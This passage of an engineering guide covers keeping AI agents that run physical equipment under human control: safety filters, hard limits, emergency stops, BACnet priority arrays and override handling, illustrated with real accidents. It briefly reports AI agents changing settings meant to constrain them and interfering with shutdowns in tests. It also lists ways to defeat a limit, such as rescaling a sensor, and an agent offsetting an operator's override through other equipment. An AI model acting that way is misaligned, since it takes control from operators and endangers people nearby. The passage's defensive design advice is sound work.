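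A mathematical safety filter leaves the agent in charge but changes its command as little as possible to keep the equipment safe. One common type uses a control barrier function, *h*, which is positive in safe states and zero at the limit. The filter allows only commands for which

rate of change of *h* ≥ −α × *h*

where α is a constant that sets how quickly the equipment may approach the limit. For the tank, *h* can be the distance between the water and a chosen maximum level. With α = 0.1 per minute and a variable-speed pump, the filter works like this when the agent asks for a rise of 4 cm a minute:

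| Distance below the limit | Fastest rise allowed | What the pump does |
|---|---|---|
| 100 cm | 10 cm a minute | 4 cm a minute, as requested |
| 40 cm | 4 cm a minute | 4 cm a minute, as requested |
| 20 cm | 2 cm a minute | 2 cm a minute |
| 5 cm | 0.5 cm a minute | 0.5 cm a minute |

The water rises more and more slowly and, in theory, never passes the limit. This guarantee depends on an accurate model of the tank and a correct level reading. Both this filter and the Simplex switch would fail if the gauge stuck, so neither can replace an independent cut-off.

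In *Large Language Models in the Loop*, Du and Chan (2026) recommend using a language model as a slow supervisor that adjusts targets and constraints, with a fast, certified controller below it and a safety filter on every output. They treat the model's delays and failed calls like those of an unreliable network, and its false outputs as disturbances of limited size. If the fast controller can tolerate disturbances of that size, the system stays stable.

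Du and Chan's stability argument seems to have a serious weakness, because nobody knows in advance how wrong a language model can be. Hard limits on the setpoint partly fix this. If the PLC accepts only setpoints from 18 to 24 °C, and the right setpoint is in that range, an accepted setpoint can be off by at most 6 degrees, however absurd the model's reasoning. Du and Chan call their argument "a design template, not a theorem" and identify the lack of formal proofs as the field's main open problem.

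### Recovery plans that a program checks first

In two papers from June 2026, by overlapping teams at Imperial College London and Helmut Schmidt University in Hamburg, a language model proposes actions to recover from equipment faults, and other software checks each one. The software returns rejected actions to the model with a reason. After a fixed number of attempts, an engineered fallback takes over.

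*From Detection to Action* tested the method on two simulated plants. The first was a mixing unit with four tanks, a main pump and a bypass pump, where the model chose which valves and pumps to switch on. The second was a chemical reactor with ordinary controllers for temperature, level and inflow, where it chose their setpoints. The researchers ran each fault ten times with two small models from OpenAI, both now old:

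| Plant and fault | Successes, GPT-4.1-mini | Successes, GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing unit: failed pump | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Mixing unit: weakened pump | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Mixing unit: clogged pipe | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Mixing unit: faulty sensor | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Mixing unit: leak | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Reactor: fouled cooling surface | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Reactor: weakened pump | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
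| Reactor: cooling valve stuck nearly closed | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

For the reactor, the researchers counted a run as a failure if the fallback had to take over, even if the plant kept operating safely. A failure therefore means that the model could not solve the problem, not that an accident occurred.

On the mixing unit, GPT-4o-mini never left out a pump or valve that the plan required, but it sometimes added one, and a check for missing actions alone would not have caught these errors. With the weakened pump, 71 of its 184 activations were wrong because it kept switching on the main pump after the plan had ruled it out. Telling it what was wrong fixed only 44% of the runs that needed correction.

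With the fouled reactor, the cooling valve was already fully open and the temperature was still rising. A successful recovery reduced the inflow, so the reaction produced less heat, but output also fell. Average run time ranged from 33 to 52 seconds, depending on the plant and model, which is fast enough for a slow process but far too slow for a closing press.

The tutorial by Vyas and colleagues gives no performance figures, but it provides both simulated plants as open software and explains how to choose between a rule-based check and a simulation. A rule-based check takes almost no time and can catch a reference to a non-existent valve or a forbidden sequence. It can't detect that a permitted temperature is unreachable because the cooling is already at its maximum. A simulation can, but it takes longer, so the model gets fewer attempts. The tutorial also recommends logging every proposal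 with its verdict and outcome, and replaying recorded faults whenever the model changes.

The results are promising, but the conditions were favourable. Separate software identified the fault for the model, and a simulation can check a plan only against faults that someone has modelled. In the tutorial's reactor, the same simulation serves as both the plant and the check on proposals, so the check matches the equipment exactly, whereas a real reactor will differ from its simulation.

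The samples are also small. Even 50 successes in 50 runs are compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 6%, at the 95% confidence level. Showing a rate below the single valve's 0.009 would take about 340 runs without a failure, and those runs would have to represent the faults that actually occur. A language model's good test record therefore doesn't justify leaving out the valve.

### Keeping the limits out of reach

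In incidents in 2026, AI agents changed settings that people had put in place to constrain them. A limit on equipment must therefore be set where the agent cannot change it. An instruction in the agent's prompt is not enough, and neither is a maximum temperature stored in a database that the agent's account can edit.

A limit can be defeated without changing its set value. If a cut-off acts at 180 °C, rescaling the sensor so that 200 °C reads as 170 °C effectively raises the limit. Editing the controller's program, turning on a bypass or resetting the timer that ends a bypass can have the same effect. The agent's account, and any other account it can use, should therefore have no write access to the limit, the sensor scaling, the program, the bypass or its timer. The agent can safely read the limit, and should, so that it can avoid reaching it.

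For the most dangerous equipment, a physical barrier is better than a permission setting. The cut-off can be a device with a dial in a locked cabinet and no incoming network connection, or a separate safety PLC with its key switch in "Run". Passwords are weaker because people share them, as the supervisor at Sterigenics did. An agent that reads staff email could find a password but couldn't copy a metal key. But someone has to walk to the cabinet to change the limit, which is inconvenient in a company with a hundred boilers. A limit that needs frequent changes probably belongs in the ordinary controller, with a fixed cut-off beyond it.

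## Stopping equipment before it injures someone

A high-temperature cut-off often has minutes to act, but a closing door can crush a child within a second, and a room full of nitrogen can make someone collapse before they notice anything wrong. Protection against these faster hazards has to detect the person or the gas early enough for the equipment to stop before anyone is hurt.

### Garage doors before and after 1993

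In the 1980s, motorised garage doors in the United States killed about six children a year. The victims were aged 2 to 14 and were trying to leave the garage as the door closed, according to the US Consumer Product Safety Commission's warning *43 Children Die Parents Urged To Replace Unsafe Garage Door Openers*. Some older openers did not reverse the door when it hit something.

In 1990 Congress made part of an industry safety standard compulsory for automatic garage door openers made from 1991. In the main test, described in CPSC's *Safety Commission Proposes Rules For Automatic Garage Door Openers*, a closing door must reverse within two seconds of touching a block two inches (5 cm) high on the floor. From 1 January 1993, new openers also needed a second protection. *15 YEARS AGO*, from the door manufacturers' trade association DASMA, says the expected choices were a light beam across the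 opening or a "safety edge", a touch-sensitive strip on the door. A beam can stop the door before it touches anyone, and the reversal still protects a child whom the beam misses.

The commission's running totals give a rough picture of what happened next. CPSC (1991) counted 46 deaths by the end of 1990. DASMA (2014) cites a count of 54 by October 1992, and CPSC's *Garage Door Operators/Gate Operators* gives 62 by November 1996. Subtracting each total from the next produces these rates:

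| Period | Child deaths | Deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| March 1982 – June 1989 | 43 | 5.9 |
| July 1989 – December 1990 | 3 | 2.0 |
| January 1991 – October 1992 | 8 | 4.4 |
| November 1992 – November 1996 | 8 | 2.0 |

Deaths averaged 5.1 a year across the whole period before November 1992, so the later figure is about 60% lower. Injuries fell much less, from 3.5 a year to 2.9, though the earlier count covers only serious injuries and the later one may include milder ones.

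These figures are consistent with a rule that worked, but they don't prove it. The rate was already 2.0 in 1989–90, before any federal rule applied. Some of the variation may come from deaths that the commission confirmed late, which subtraction puts in the wrong period. The rule also covered only new openers, and millions of old ones stayed in use, so its effect should have grown over many years. Some of the early fall probably came from the commission's publicity urging families to disconnect old openers. But the number of motorised doors was presumably rising, which would hide part of the improvement. Comparing deaths per million openers by year of manufacture would be a much better test.

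The block test is more convincing than the statistics. If a door reverses when it touches a 5 cm block, it will very probably reverse when it touches a child on the floor. But the test covers only a door that is closing normally. The commission's staff later found several cases of children who had been trapped under partly open doors. CPSC (2015) records two further votes to accept changes to the standard that should make this less likely.

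The same protection works when an owner lets an agent close the garage at night, because it is in the opener and doesn't depend on who sends the command. The commission advises testing the reversal monthly. An agent can send a reminder, but a person has to put the block on the floor for the test.

### The revolving door at Roppongi Hills

Japan had no safety standard for large automatic revolving doors when one killed a six-year-old boy on 26 March 2004. The moving edge of the door trapped his head against the fixed frame as he was entering the main tower of Roppongi Hills, an office and shopping complex in Tokyo.

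The door was 4.8 metres across and had optical and touch sensors to prevent this. The Japanese economy and transport ministries' *第１回 自動回転ドアの事故防止対策に関する検討会の開催について* (2004) says the complex's revolving doors had already caused 32 accidents, ten of which sent someone to hospital by ambulance. In one of them, in December 2003, a door caught another six-year-old.

To stop people rushing in, the building's managers put up poles joined by belts, but the belts swung into the range of a ceiling sensor and kept stopping the door. Raising the sensor's minimum detection height from 80 cm to 120 cm ended the false stops, but the boy was 117 cm tall. The Japan Times' *Deadly doors sensor was set at 135 cm* (2004) reports that police put the minimum even higher, at 135 cm. A second sensor near the floor covered only the lowest 15 cm, so most of a small child's body was outside the range of both.

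The belts were meant to protect children, but they caused false stops, and the adjustment made to end those stops removed a better protection. Moving or tightening the belts would have been safer.

The door was also very heavy, at 2.7 tonnes. The European design it was based on weighed about 0.9 tonnes, but Japanese versions added stronger steel parts to resist wind, then motors on the rotating section, then decorative stainless steel. *A Revolving Door Accident and the Door Structure* (Hatamura, 2014) describes a private investigation that recreated the accident with a crash dummy and measured a crushing force of about 6,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 600 kg. Hatamura argues that the door itself should be inherently safe, with sensors and brakes as a supplement, and that the people responsible were so busy with frequent small accidents that they never asked how bad one could be.

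A court later convicted two former managers of the building company and a former director of the manufacturer. The judge held that they could have foreseen the accident because similar doors had already caused other accidents, according to The Japan Times.

### Working out the stopping distance

Any moving machine travels some distance between the moment a sensor detects a person and the moment it stops:

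stopping distance = speed × reaction time + braking distance

The Roppongi door was 4.8 metres in diameter and turned 3.2 times a minute, so its edge moved at π × 4.8 × 3.2 ÷ 60 = 0.80 metres a second. The manufacturer said the door moved about 25 cm after its sensors tripped, according to The Japan Times' *Deadly Roppongi door draws scrutiny* (2004). If the sensors and brakes took 0.1 seconds to react, the door travelled 8 cm before braking began and 17 cm while braking.

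With the same brakes, braking distance rises with the square of the speed and in proportion to the weight. That gives estimates for some alternatives:

| Door | Reaction | Braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| As installed, 80 cm a second | 8 cm | 17 cm | 25 cm |
| A third of the weight, same speed | 8 cm | 6 cm | 14 cm |
| Same weight, 65 cm a second | 6.5 cm | 11 cm | about 18 cm |
| Same weight, 35 cm a second | 3.5 cm | 3 cm | about 7 cm |

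A young child's head is about 15 cm wide, and the installed door needed 25 cm to stop. To avoid squeezing the head, the door had to detect the child while the gap was at least 40 cm wide. At that speed, the gap shrinks from 40 cm to 15 cm in 0.3 seconds, and no sensor could protect a child who ran in during that time. The boy reportedly ran in just before the opening closed, so a correctly set sensor might not have saved him. A lighter or slower door, or a barrier that kept children away from the edge, would have given him a better chance.

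METI and MLIT's guideline, *自動回転ドアの事故防止対策に関するガイドライン* (2004), limits the edge of a large revolving door to 65 cm a second. Unless the door has a clutch or folding wings, its braking distance must also be shorter than the distance the rubber padding can compress, so that the padding, rather than the child, absorbs the last of the movement. But the guideline measures braking distance from the moment the brakes start to act, so a designer still has to allow for the reaction distance.

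The installed door was only slightly outside foreign practice. METI and MLIT's full report, *自動回転ドアの事故防止対策について* (2004), says a voluntary British standard allowed a 24 cm braking distance for a door of this size. Complying with such a standard would have done little to protect a child the sensor could not detect.

Japan's 466 large revolving doors had 264 accidents, according to the same report, and 22 were serious (requiring a month or more of treatment). Of the 22 people seriously injured, 17 were 70 or older, and most had fallen. An Osaka department store slowed one model of door after each serious injury, from 2.9 turns a minute to 2.7, 2.6 and then 2.4, but at 2.4 a door still broke an 80-year-old woman's cheekbone. Sudden stops can also cause injuries, because people inside may walk into the wing ahead. The guideline therefore suggests braking more gently when the door might bump someone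 from behind than when someone is trapped.

The Roppongi managers had asked for a faster door to handle the crowds, and the manufacturer had set it to its maximum speed. An agent told to reduce queues and false stops would have the same reasons to speed up the door and narrow the sensor's view. Under the guideline, nobody should be able to change a door's control settings easily, deliberately or by accident, and managers must first check that any change is safe. A sensible sensor check after every adjustment is to move a child-sized dummy into the gap at several heights.

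### A nitrogen release in Georgia

Gas and liquid need a similar calculation. On 28 January 2021, liquid nitrogen overflowed from a freezer at Foundation Food Group's poultry plant in Gainesville, Georgia. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Fatal Liquid Nitrogen Release at Foundation Food Group* (2023) traces the overflow to a "bubbler tube" that measured the liquid's level. The tube releases gas at its submerged end, and the pressure needed to push the gas out rises with the liquid's depth. If something lifts the end, the reading falls, as it did when the sensors at Taum Sauk moved. Maintenance work had probably bent this tube, and the clamp meant to hold it had been missing since manufacture.

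Nothing else was in place to prevent an overflow, since the design had no independent high-level shut-off. The room had no oxygen monitor to close the supply and warn people to leave. It was also partly enclosed and lower than the surrounding floor, and it had no mechanical ventilation.

Two maintenance workers who were trying to fix the freezer died first. Nobody found them for 30 to 60 minutes, until a colleague went looking and saw a cloud four to five feet high. At least 14 employees then went to investigate or attempt a rescue. Four of them died, and three others and a firefighter suffered serious injuries. The company had not trained its staff to recognise the danger.

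Nitrogen makes up most of the air and isn't poisonous, but liquid nitrogen expands to roughly 700 times its volume as it warms, pushing out the oxygen. In a room of 100 m³, about 100 litres of liquid would halve the oxygen if the gas mixed evenly. Cold nitrogen sinks, so the air near the floor would have even less oxygen.

The amount that escapes before a shut-off takes effect is:

amount released = flow × (detection time + valve closing time) + liquid left in the pipe

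Suppose a freezer leaks 20 litres a minute, a monitor detects the gas after 30 seconds, the valve takes 10 seconds to close, and the pipe beyond it holds 5 litres. About 18 litres escape, which would lower the oxygen in the 100 m³ room from 21% to about 18%. If the leak continues for half an hour before anyone notices, 600 litres escape and almost no oxygen remains. The valve should therefore be close to the freezer, so that less can escape from the pipe after it closes, and the button that closes it should be farther away.

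One problem CSB examined was the position of the emergency stops. It recommended that Messer, which owned the freezer and leased it to the plant, check that its customers can reach these devices safely during a release. It also asked the National Fire Protection Association for guidance on where to put manual valves and emergency buttons. A button beside the freezer is useless once the room has filled with nitrogen, because anyone who goes to press it may be asphyxiated too. A button outside each exit is much better, and an oxygen monitor that closes the valve automatically is better still. Messer has since redesigned its freezers with several protections against overflow.

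### Three ways to stop a machine

Engineers divide stops into three categories, which differ in what happens to the power:

| Category | What happens | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power to the motors and other actuators goes off at once | A light conveyor that friction soon stops |
| 1 | The controls bring the machine to rest under power, then the power goes off | A heavy spinning drum |
| 2 | The controls bring the machine to rest, and the power stays on | An ordinary pause in production |

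According to Control Design's *Standards and options for e-stops*, an emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, depending on a risk assessment. Category 2 is unsuitable because it leaves the motors powered, so a fault or a stray command could restart them while someone's hand is inside the machine.

Some machines need power to stop quickly, so cutting the power at once is not always the safest choice. Suppose the surface of a drum moves at 10 metres a second. It travels another 200 metres if the drum coasts steadily to rest over 40 seconds, but only 10 metres if the motor brakes the drum in two seconds.

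Cutting power can also endanger people. An electromagnet drops its load when it loses power, and a chemical tank may overheat if its cooling pump stops. Leuze, a maker of industrial sensors, says an emergency stop must cover the whole machine unless that would create hazards. In a nitrogen freezer room, for example, the emergency stop should close the supply valve but leave the extractor fan running.

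The designer also has to plan for someone who is already trapped, because a brake that stayed locked would hold that person in place. At Roppongi Hills, the boy's mother and bystanders pushed the door backwards by hand to free him. The Japanese guideline now requires an emergency button that stops the door and then allows people to turn it backwards or fold its wings.

Motor Control Warehouse's *Implementing Emergency Stop Systems*, a supplier's guide, describes emergency stops as backup protection. Under the stopping-distance formula, the edge of the Roppongi door travels 80 cm in the one second a bystander might need to notice an accident and press the button, then about 25 cm more before it stops. The button may limit an injury or protect the next person, but it will seldom prevent the first contact.

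### Keeping the stop independent of the agent

If the signal from a stop button has to pass through an agent, the agent's response time counts as reaction time. An agent that answered in two seconds would add 160 cm to the Roppongi door's stopping distance. The agent could also crash, lose its network connection or decide that the button press was a mistake. Language-model agents have interfered with software shutdowns in tests.

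The stop button should therefore cut power to the actuators directly, or trigger a safety controller that the agent cannot write to. A separate contact can signal to the agent that the machine has stopped, so it doesn't keep sending commands or report a fault. The agent may also request a stop, but it must have no way to prevent or delay one.

Shutting down the agent's software does not normally stop a conveyor, because the PLC keeps it running at the last speed the agent set. A "stop AI" button on a screen can mislead someone who urgently needs the conveyor to stop. The label should describe what the button does, for example "return to ordinary control", and the screen should not use the red and yellow of an emergency stop.

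### Restarting

A stopped machine is dangerous if it can start again unexpectedly. A diagram in ISO (1996) shows the emergency stop being reset before the machine can be restarted. Resetting should only make a restart possible. Starting the machine should take another deliberate act by someone who has checked that nobody is in danger.

This matters even more with an agent, because software often repeats a command that has failed. Suppose a worker presses the stop button on a packing machine and reaches in to remove a crushed box. The agent detects that production has halted and sends "start" every ten seconds. A colleague assumes the job is finished and resets the button. If the machine accepts the agent's next command, it starts within ten seconds with the worker's arm inside.

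The controller should discard every command that arrives while the machine is stopped. After a reset, it should accept a start command only from a physical control near the machine, where the person using it can clearly see the danger area. On a large machine, where one person can't see every side, each worker who goes inside needs a personal lock that keeps the power off until that worker removes it. The agent can resume sending commands once a person has started the machine.

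## Giving human commands priority over the agent's

A stop button is for emergencies, but more often a person wants a fan or damper to do something different from what the agent chose, and to keep doing it until further notice. In an ordinary office, the agent, an operator and the fire alarm could all send commands to the same damper within an hour, so the control system needs a way to rank them.

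### Sixteen slots for one damper

Many building management systems exchange commands through BACnet, a standard that lets equipment from different manufacturers work together. For each output, such as a damper's position, the controller keeps a priority array of sixteen slots. Each sender writes its command into one slot, and the controller carries out the command in the lowest-numbered filled slot. *Command prioritization*, a manual from the industrial controller maker Beckhoff, explains that a sender releases a command by writing "NULL" (empty) to the same slot. If all sixteen slots are empty, the output takes a default value.

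Siemens' *Command Priorities and Priority Arrays* lists the standard names of the levels. The main ones are:

| Level | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Manual life safety | A firefighter's switch |
| 2 | Automatic life safety | The smoke-control program |
| 5 | Critical equipment control | Frost protection |
| 6 | Minimum on/off | A timer that stops a compressor from restarting too soon |
| 8 | Manual operator | An operator at a screen |
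| 16 | Lowest level | Any command sent without a stated level |

Installers can assign most of the other levels as they like. The example scheme in Beckhoff's *Priority controller* puts manual controls on the equipment cabinet at level 7 and the ordinary control program at 15. In that scheme, an agent at level 10 outranks the ordinary program but not a person.

Some automatic functions also take priority over the operator's commands. According to one manufacturer's manual on ManualsLib, when smoke control first starts, it may override a manual command from any terminal except the firefighters' panel. This makes sense because an operator who opened a damper in the morning may have gone home by the time a fire starts.

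Level 6 protects machinery from rapid switching. In an example from a WAGO controller manual, a level 1 command raises window blinds. The controller also writes "up" at level 6 and starts a five-minute timer, so the blinds stay up for five minutes even if the level 1 command is released sooner. Similarly, a compressor may keep running for some minutes after an operator switches it off at level 8, so a level 8 command can't replace an emergency stop.

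### The damper, minute by minute

Suppose an office's outdoor-air damper has a default position of 20%. The agent writes at level 10, the operator at 8 and the smoke-control program at 2.

| Time | Event | Level 2 | Level 8 | Level 10 | Damper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 08:59 | No commands yet | – | – | – | 20% |
| 09:00 | Agent requests 40% | – | – | 40% | 40% |
| 09:10 | Operator smells paint and sets 80% | – | 80% | 40% | 80% |
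| 09:15 | Agent requests 30% to save heat | – | 80% | 30% | 80% |
| 09:20 | Smoke alarm: smoke control closes the damper | 0% | 80% | 30% | 0% |
| 09:50 | False alarm: smoke control releases | – | 80% | 30% | 80% |
| 10:30 | Operator releases | – | – | 30% | 30% |
| 10:35 | Agent releases | – | – | – | 20% |

The operator's command stays in place during the alarm and takes effect again afterwards. The agent's request from 09:15 also stays in place, and it moves the damper 75 minutes later although nobody has checked that 30% is still sensible. An agent should therefore release its own command as soon as it learns of an override, and send a new one only after reading current conditions.

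Suppose the agent also writes at level 8. At 09:10 the operator's 80% replaces the agent's 40%, as it should. At 09:15 the agent writes 30% into the same slot and erases the operator's command, because a slot holds only the last value written. If the agent writes every five minutes, no override lasts longer than that. The operator sees the damper move back and may conclude that the actuator is broken. An agent that clears level 8 when it has finished also clears whatever the operator put there.

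It is easy to give an agent the operator's priority by mistake. Siemens' *Lighting Control* puts the operator's manual commands and the scheduler program both at level 8. That is tolerable for a schedule that switches lights twice a day, and even useful if the evening "off" cancels a forgotten "on". An agent that writes 288 times a day would be much more disruptive. Ewon's *Setting the command priority for a BACnet Signal in i4scada* shows how to make supervisory software write at level 8. This is reasonable while only people use the software, but an agent connected through it would get the operator's priority without anyone deciding that it should.

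Giving the agent too low a priority can lead to the same problem. If an installer forgets to specify a level, the agent's commands are written at 16, and the ordinary program at 15 blocks all of them. The agent appears not to work, and the quickest fix is to raise its priority until the damper moves.

The priority array doesn't check whether a sender is allowed to use the priority level it chooses. Chipkin's *Changing the BACnet Present Value* explains that any BACnet device or program can write to another device's writable properties. Siemens' system restricts users to the levels their privileges allow, but an owner can't assume every product does. A gateway between the agent and the building should reject any command the agent sends at a level other than the one assigned to it.

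Some values have no priority array. According to Chipkin, physical outputs always have one, but the manufacturer decides whether stored values do. Setpoints are often stored values, so an agent that only changes setpoints may be writing to values without an array. In that case, the agent's next write replaces the operator's 19 °C. An installer can check whether the setpoint has a "Priority_Array" property. If it doesn't, the agent can write to a separate value, which the controller uses only when the operator hasn't entered a setpoint.

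### Overrides that need no software

All these rankings depend on a working controller and a correct configuration. Some overrides work without either.

The simplest way to give human commands priority is a hand-off-auto switch on the motor's starter. In "auto", the motor follows the controller's commands. In "off", the control circuit is open, so the controller can't start the motor. In "hand", the switch itself energises the starter, so the motor runs even if the network is down. No BACnet command can override the switch, because it sits between the controller and the motor. "Hand" usually also bypasses interlocks that exist only in software, so essential protections, such as the motor's overload cut-out, have to be wired into the circuit. The agent can't tell the switch's position unless an extra contact reports it. Failure rates for these switches are hard to find, but the switches are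 simple and staff can test them in a minute.

Firefighters need the same choice for a whole building. In buildings with mechanical smoke control, Code of Massachusetts Regulations' *Fire-fighter's smoke control panel* requires an on-auto-off switch for each fan that other controls can also operate, and an open-auto-close switch for each such damper. Once a firefighter moves a switch out of "auto", no other control in the building may contradict it. The panel must be able to override devices that protect the building or equipment, such as freeze and high-temperature cut-outs, but not electrical disconnects. Another manual on ManualsLib says that the panel must also override hand-off-auto switches elsewhere, so a fan that someone switched off because it was noisy can still remove smoke. A city ordinance, American Legal Publishing's *Fan override controls*, also requires that firefighters be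 able to move a switch out of "auto" and back without resetting any of the life-safety system.

The panel is probably more dependable than the equipment it commands. The Fire Code Reform Centre's *Reliability of Stair Pressurisation & Zone Smoke Control Systems* (1998) estimated a 0.3% chance that a panel checked monthly would be out of order, and an 8.6% chance for a damper checked every six months. Both figures were calculated from general failure rates rather than observed in real fires.

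Milke and Ayoub (2021), in *Reliability of Fire Dampers, Smoke Dampers and Smoke Control Systems*, surveyed firms that inspect the equipment. In existing buildings, inspectors found something to repair or adjust in 61 of 149 inspection projects on fans that keep smoke out of stairwells. In new buildings they did so in 100 of 118, which Milke and Ayoub consider normal because engineers have to tune a new system. Only ten firms reported inspections in each group, and a system that needs adjustment might still work in a fire. But these figures are high enough that an owner shouldn't assume a switch on the panel will produce the right airflow. Codes quoted in *How reliable is your smoke control system* (ACHR News) require verification of the manual override and of power beyond every disconnect switch.

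The lift fire control switch failed during the Grenfell Tower fire in London on 14 June 2017. It should have brought the lifts to the ground floor and put them under firefighters' control. The first firefighter to try it, at 1:01 a.m., felt the key hit a stop, and a second attempt at 1:33 also failed. Residents could still use the lifts. Inside Housing reports that three people are thought to have died after their lift stopped at the 10th floor and filled with smoke.

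The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report* (2024) concluded that the key was most likely the wrong size. Replacement keys could take up to four weeks to arrive, so firefighters often bought their own online. Investigators later tried five keys in the tower's switch. Two, including one from eBay, worked normally; two would have needed force; and one did not work. The switch also contained builders' debris. An insurance engineer said he had tested it two months before the fire, but the inquiry thought it had probably not been tested regularly. By 2015, someone had also apparently disconnected an automatic system for recalling the lifts.

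Elevator World's *LEIA Looks at Industry Implications of Grenfell Phase 2 Report* (2024) says the inquiry's earlier recommendation on lifts led to requirements in the Fire Safety (England) Regulations 2022. The inquiry's Phase 2 report recommended that the government seek advice on whether to standardise switches and keys. The UK government's *Progress report May 2026* (2026) marks this as complete because the government has sought the advice, but some keys may still not fit. A building owner can check by asking the local fire crew to try their own key.

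The equivalent for a door held shut by an electromagnet is a release button that cuts the magnet's power. The International Building Code, on which most US building codes are based, requires one beside electrically locked exit doors that normally unlock when a sensor detects someone approaching. The button must interrupt the power directly, independently of other electronics, and the door must stay unlocked for at least 30 seconds. A button that only sends a request to the access server is not good enough, even if it normally works, because it won't open the door when the server fails. Here too, failure rates are hard to find.

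### Overrides that nobody released

An override that holds until someone releases it stays in force even after everyone has forgotten it. For example, an operator may believe that outdoor air can't help with cooling on a warm day and set the damper to its minimum. If nobody releases the override, the building will run its chillers on many days when dry outdoor air could have provided part of the cooling.

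Good measurements of how common this is are hard to find. KODE Labs says its software for finding overrides commonly reveals hundreds or thousands of active ones across large retail portfolios, many of them weeks or months old and some with no recorded reason. That is plausible, but it is a vendor's claim, made without the total number of controls for comparison.

*Empirical Analysis of the Prevalence of HVAC Faults in Commercial Buildings* (Crowe, Chen and colleagues, 2023), the largest study of faults in US heating and ventilation, analysed fault reports covering more than 60,000 pieces of equipment. On an average day, 40% of air handlers had at least one reported fault. Some of those faults may have been forgotten overrides, but the study doesn't count overrides separately, so it doesn't show how common they are. The problem may be smaller in homes. ASHRAE's *How users overriding smart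 thermostats affects energy performance* describes research that found overrides affected running time and energy use less than one might expect.

A single forgotten override can still be expensive. Suppose an office needs a 5 kW fan for 60 hours a week and someone leaves its switch in "hand". The fan runs an extra 108 hours a week, using 540 kWh more. At 15 cents per kWh, that is about $4,200 a year, not counting the cost of heating or cooling the additional air.

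Operators often have a reason for overriding the automatic controls. *Operational Effectiveness in Use of BAS* (Bobker, Joseph and colleagues, 2013) draws on years of teaching building operators and reports that operators are likely to override a control sequence they don't understand. It also warns that they will bypass outside optimisation software more often unless it tells them which mode it is using and what it is going to do. An agent that shows "damper at 30% because the air is clean and it is 2 °C outside" will probably provoke fewer overrides than one that shows only "30%".

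### Choosing how an override ends

There are three common remedies for forgotten overrides: an expiry time, a list that someone reviews, and release when the shift changes. Suppose staff forget one override a week. The average number of forgotten overrides in force is the number forgotten per week multiplied by how many weeks each one lasts:

| Remedy | How long a forgotten override lasts | Average number in force |
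|---|---|---|
| None, and staff find each one after six months | 26 weeks | 26 |
| Weekly review of a list | Half a week on average | 0.5 |
| Expiry after 24 hours | One day | 0.14 |
| Release at the end of each eight-hour shift | Four hours on average | 0.02 |

A weekly review removes about 98% of the problem if someone does it. It is also the only one of the three in which a person considers each override before it ends. The list needs to show who made each override, when and why, and the software has to record these details because the sixteen slots hold only values. Some screens mark overrides, but an operator has to be looking at the screen to notice. In Union Station's *Controlling BACnet priority levels*, for example, an icon turns orange when someone enters a value at priority 8 or higher.

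Automatic expiry of human overrides works best for comfort settings. Buildings' *The After-Hours HVAC Blind Spot* describes a wall button that keeps the ventilation running on a Friday evening, with no record of who pressed it. The article recommends default durations, named users and monthly reports. If this kind of override expires too early, someone still at work feels warm and presses the button again.

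Automatic expiry is unsafe when the override is protecting someone or something. Suppose a pipe is leaking onto an electrical panel and an operator closes its valve at level 8. If the override expires at 2 a.m., an old "open" command from the agent takes effect and water flows again with nobody there. Commands from firefighters' switches must not expire either, and neither should an override that keeps a damper open because of fumes. Releasing all overrides at a shift change has the same danger, and several devices may move at once. It is safer for the incoming operator to go through the list and confirm or release each override.

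An interlock bypass should expire, because ending it restores a protection, while ending an override may remove one. When setting up an override, the operator can ask what would happen if it ended at 3 a.m. with the agent in control. If someone could get hurt or something could flood, the override should stay active until a person releases it, and the system should keep reminding a named person about it.

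### What the agent may command

An owner can turn all this into a short specification for the agent's supplier:

1. The agent has its own account, which no person or other program uses.
2. It writes only at level 10, or at another level below every human one, and the gateway rejects anything else.
3. It can release its own commands but never a person's. If an override looks forgotten, the agent may report it and ask someone to release it.
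4. The building management system notifies the agent of every override, including a change at a hand-off-auto switch. The agent then releases its own command for that device.
5. While an override is active, the agent doesn't use other equipment to counteract it.
6. After the override ends, the agent reads current conditions before it sends a new command.

BACnet already provides much of the fourth item. The OPC Foundation's *Terms used from BACnet standard* describes a "change of value" service that notifies other programs when a value changes. The agent can compare the new value with its own command and, if they differ, read the priority array to see which level is in control. It should also receive any reason the operator gave, because it can't infer from "80%" alone that the room is full of paint fumes.

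The fifth item is the hardest to enforce. In the paint example, the damper is at 80% and cold air is entering. The agent still has a target of 21 °C and an instruction to save energy, so it cuts the supply fan from full speed to 30%. The operator's command at level 8 is still in place and the agent wrote only at level 10, but the office now gets perhaps a third of the fresh air the operator wanted. The priority array can't prevent this because it ranks commands for one device at a time.

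When someone overrides a device, the agent should also release its commands to equipment that shares the same air, water or room. The ordinary control program then takes over, so the heating can still respond if, for example, the override lets in cold air. The hazard analysis should have identified which devices belong together, and the gateway can enforce the grouping by blocking the agent's commands to the whole group. This reduces energy savings while the override lasts.

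Forgotten overrides can gradually leave the agent unable to control the building's equipment, and a supplier may ask for a higher priority level for the agent as a result. The agent can help solve this problem without more authority. It can read every priority array overnight and give the operator a list each morning of overrides more than a day old, with an estimate of what each one costs.

Operators also need to know that a request typed to the agent is not an override. If someone tells the agent to keep the damper open, the agent will write the command at level 10 under its own name and can change it an hour later. Anyone who needs the damper to stay open should set it from the operator's screen or at the equipment.

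## Deciding what happens when power, network or controller fails

An operator's command at priority level 8 does nothing if the controller that ranks it has no power. Each valve will still be open, shut or stuck partway, and each door will be locked or unlocked. Someone should choose each actuator's failure state in advance, because otherwise it depends on which model the installer bought.

### Four choices for each actuator

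An actuator that stops receiving commands can open, close, hold its last position or follow a simpler local controller. The options depend on what has failed. If the agent or the network fails, the local controller still has power and measurements, so it can usually take over. If the local controller fails too, the actuator has to go to a fixed position. In a power cut, it can move there only with energy stored in something like a spring, a weight, a battery or a tank of compressed air. Many cheap motorised valves have none of these, so they hold their last position by default.

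Here is one reasonable set of choices for a building with a pool and a server room:

| Actuator | Agent or network fails | Controller or power fails | When the fixed position is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boiler fuel valve | Local thermostat | Closes | In a long frost, when pipes may freeze |
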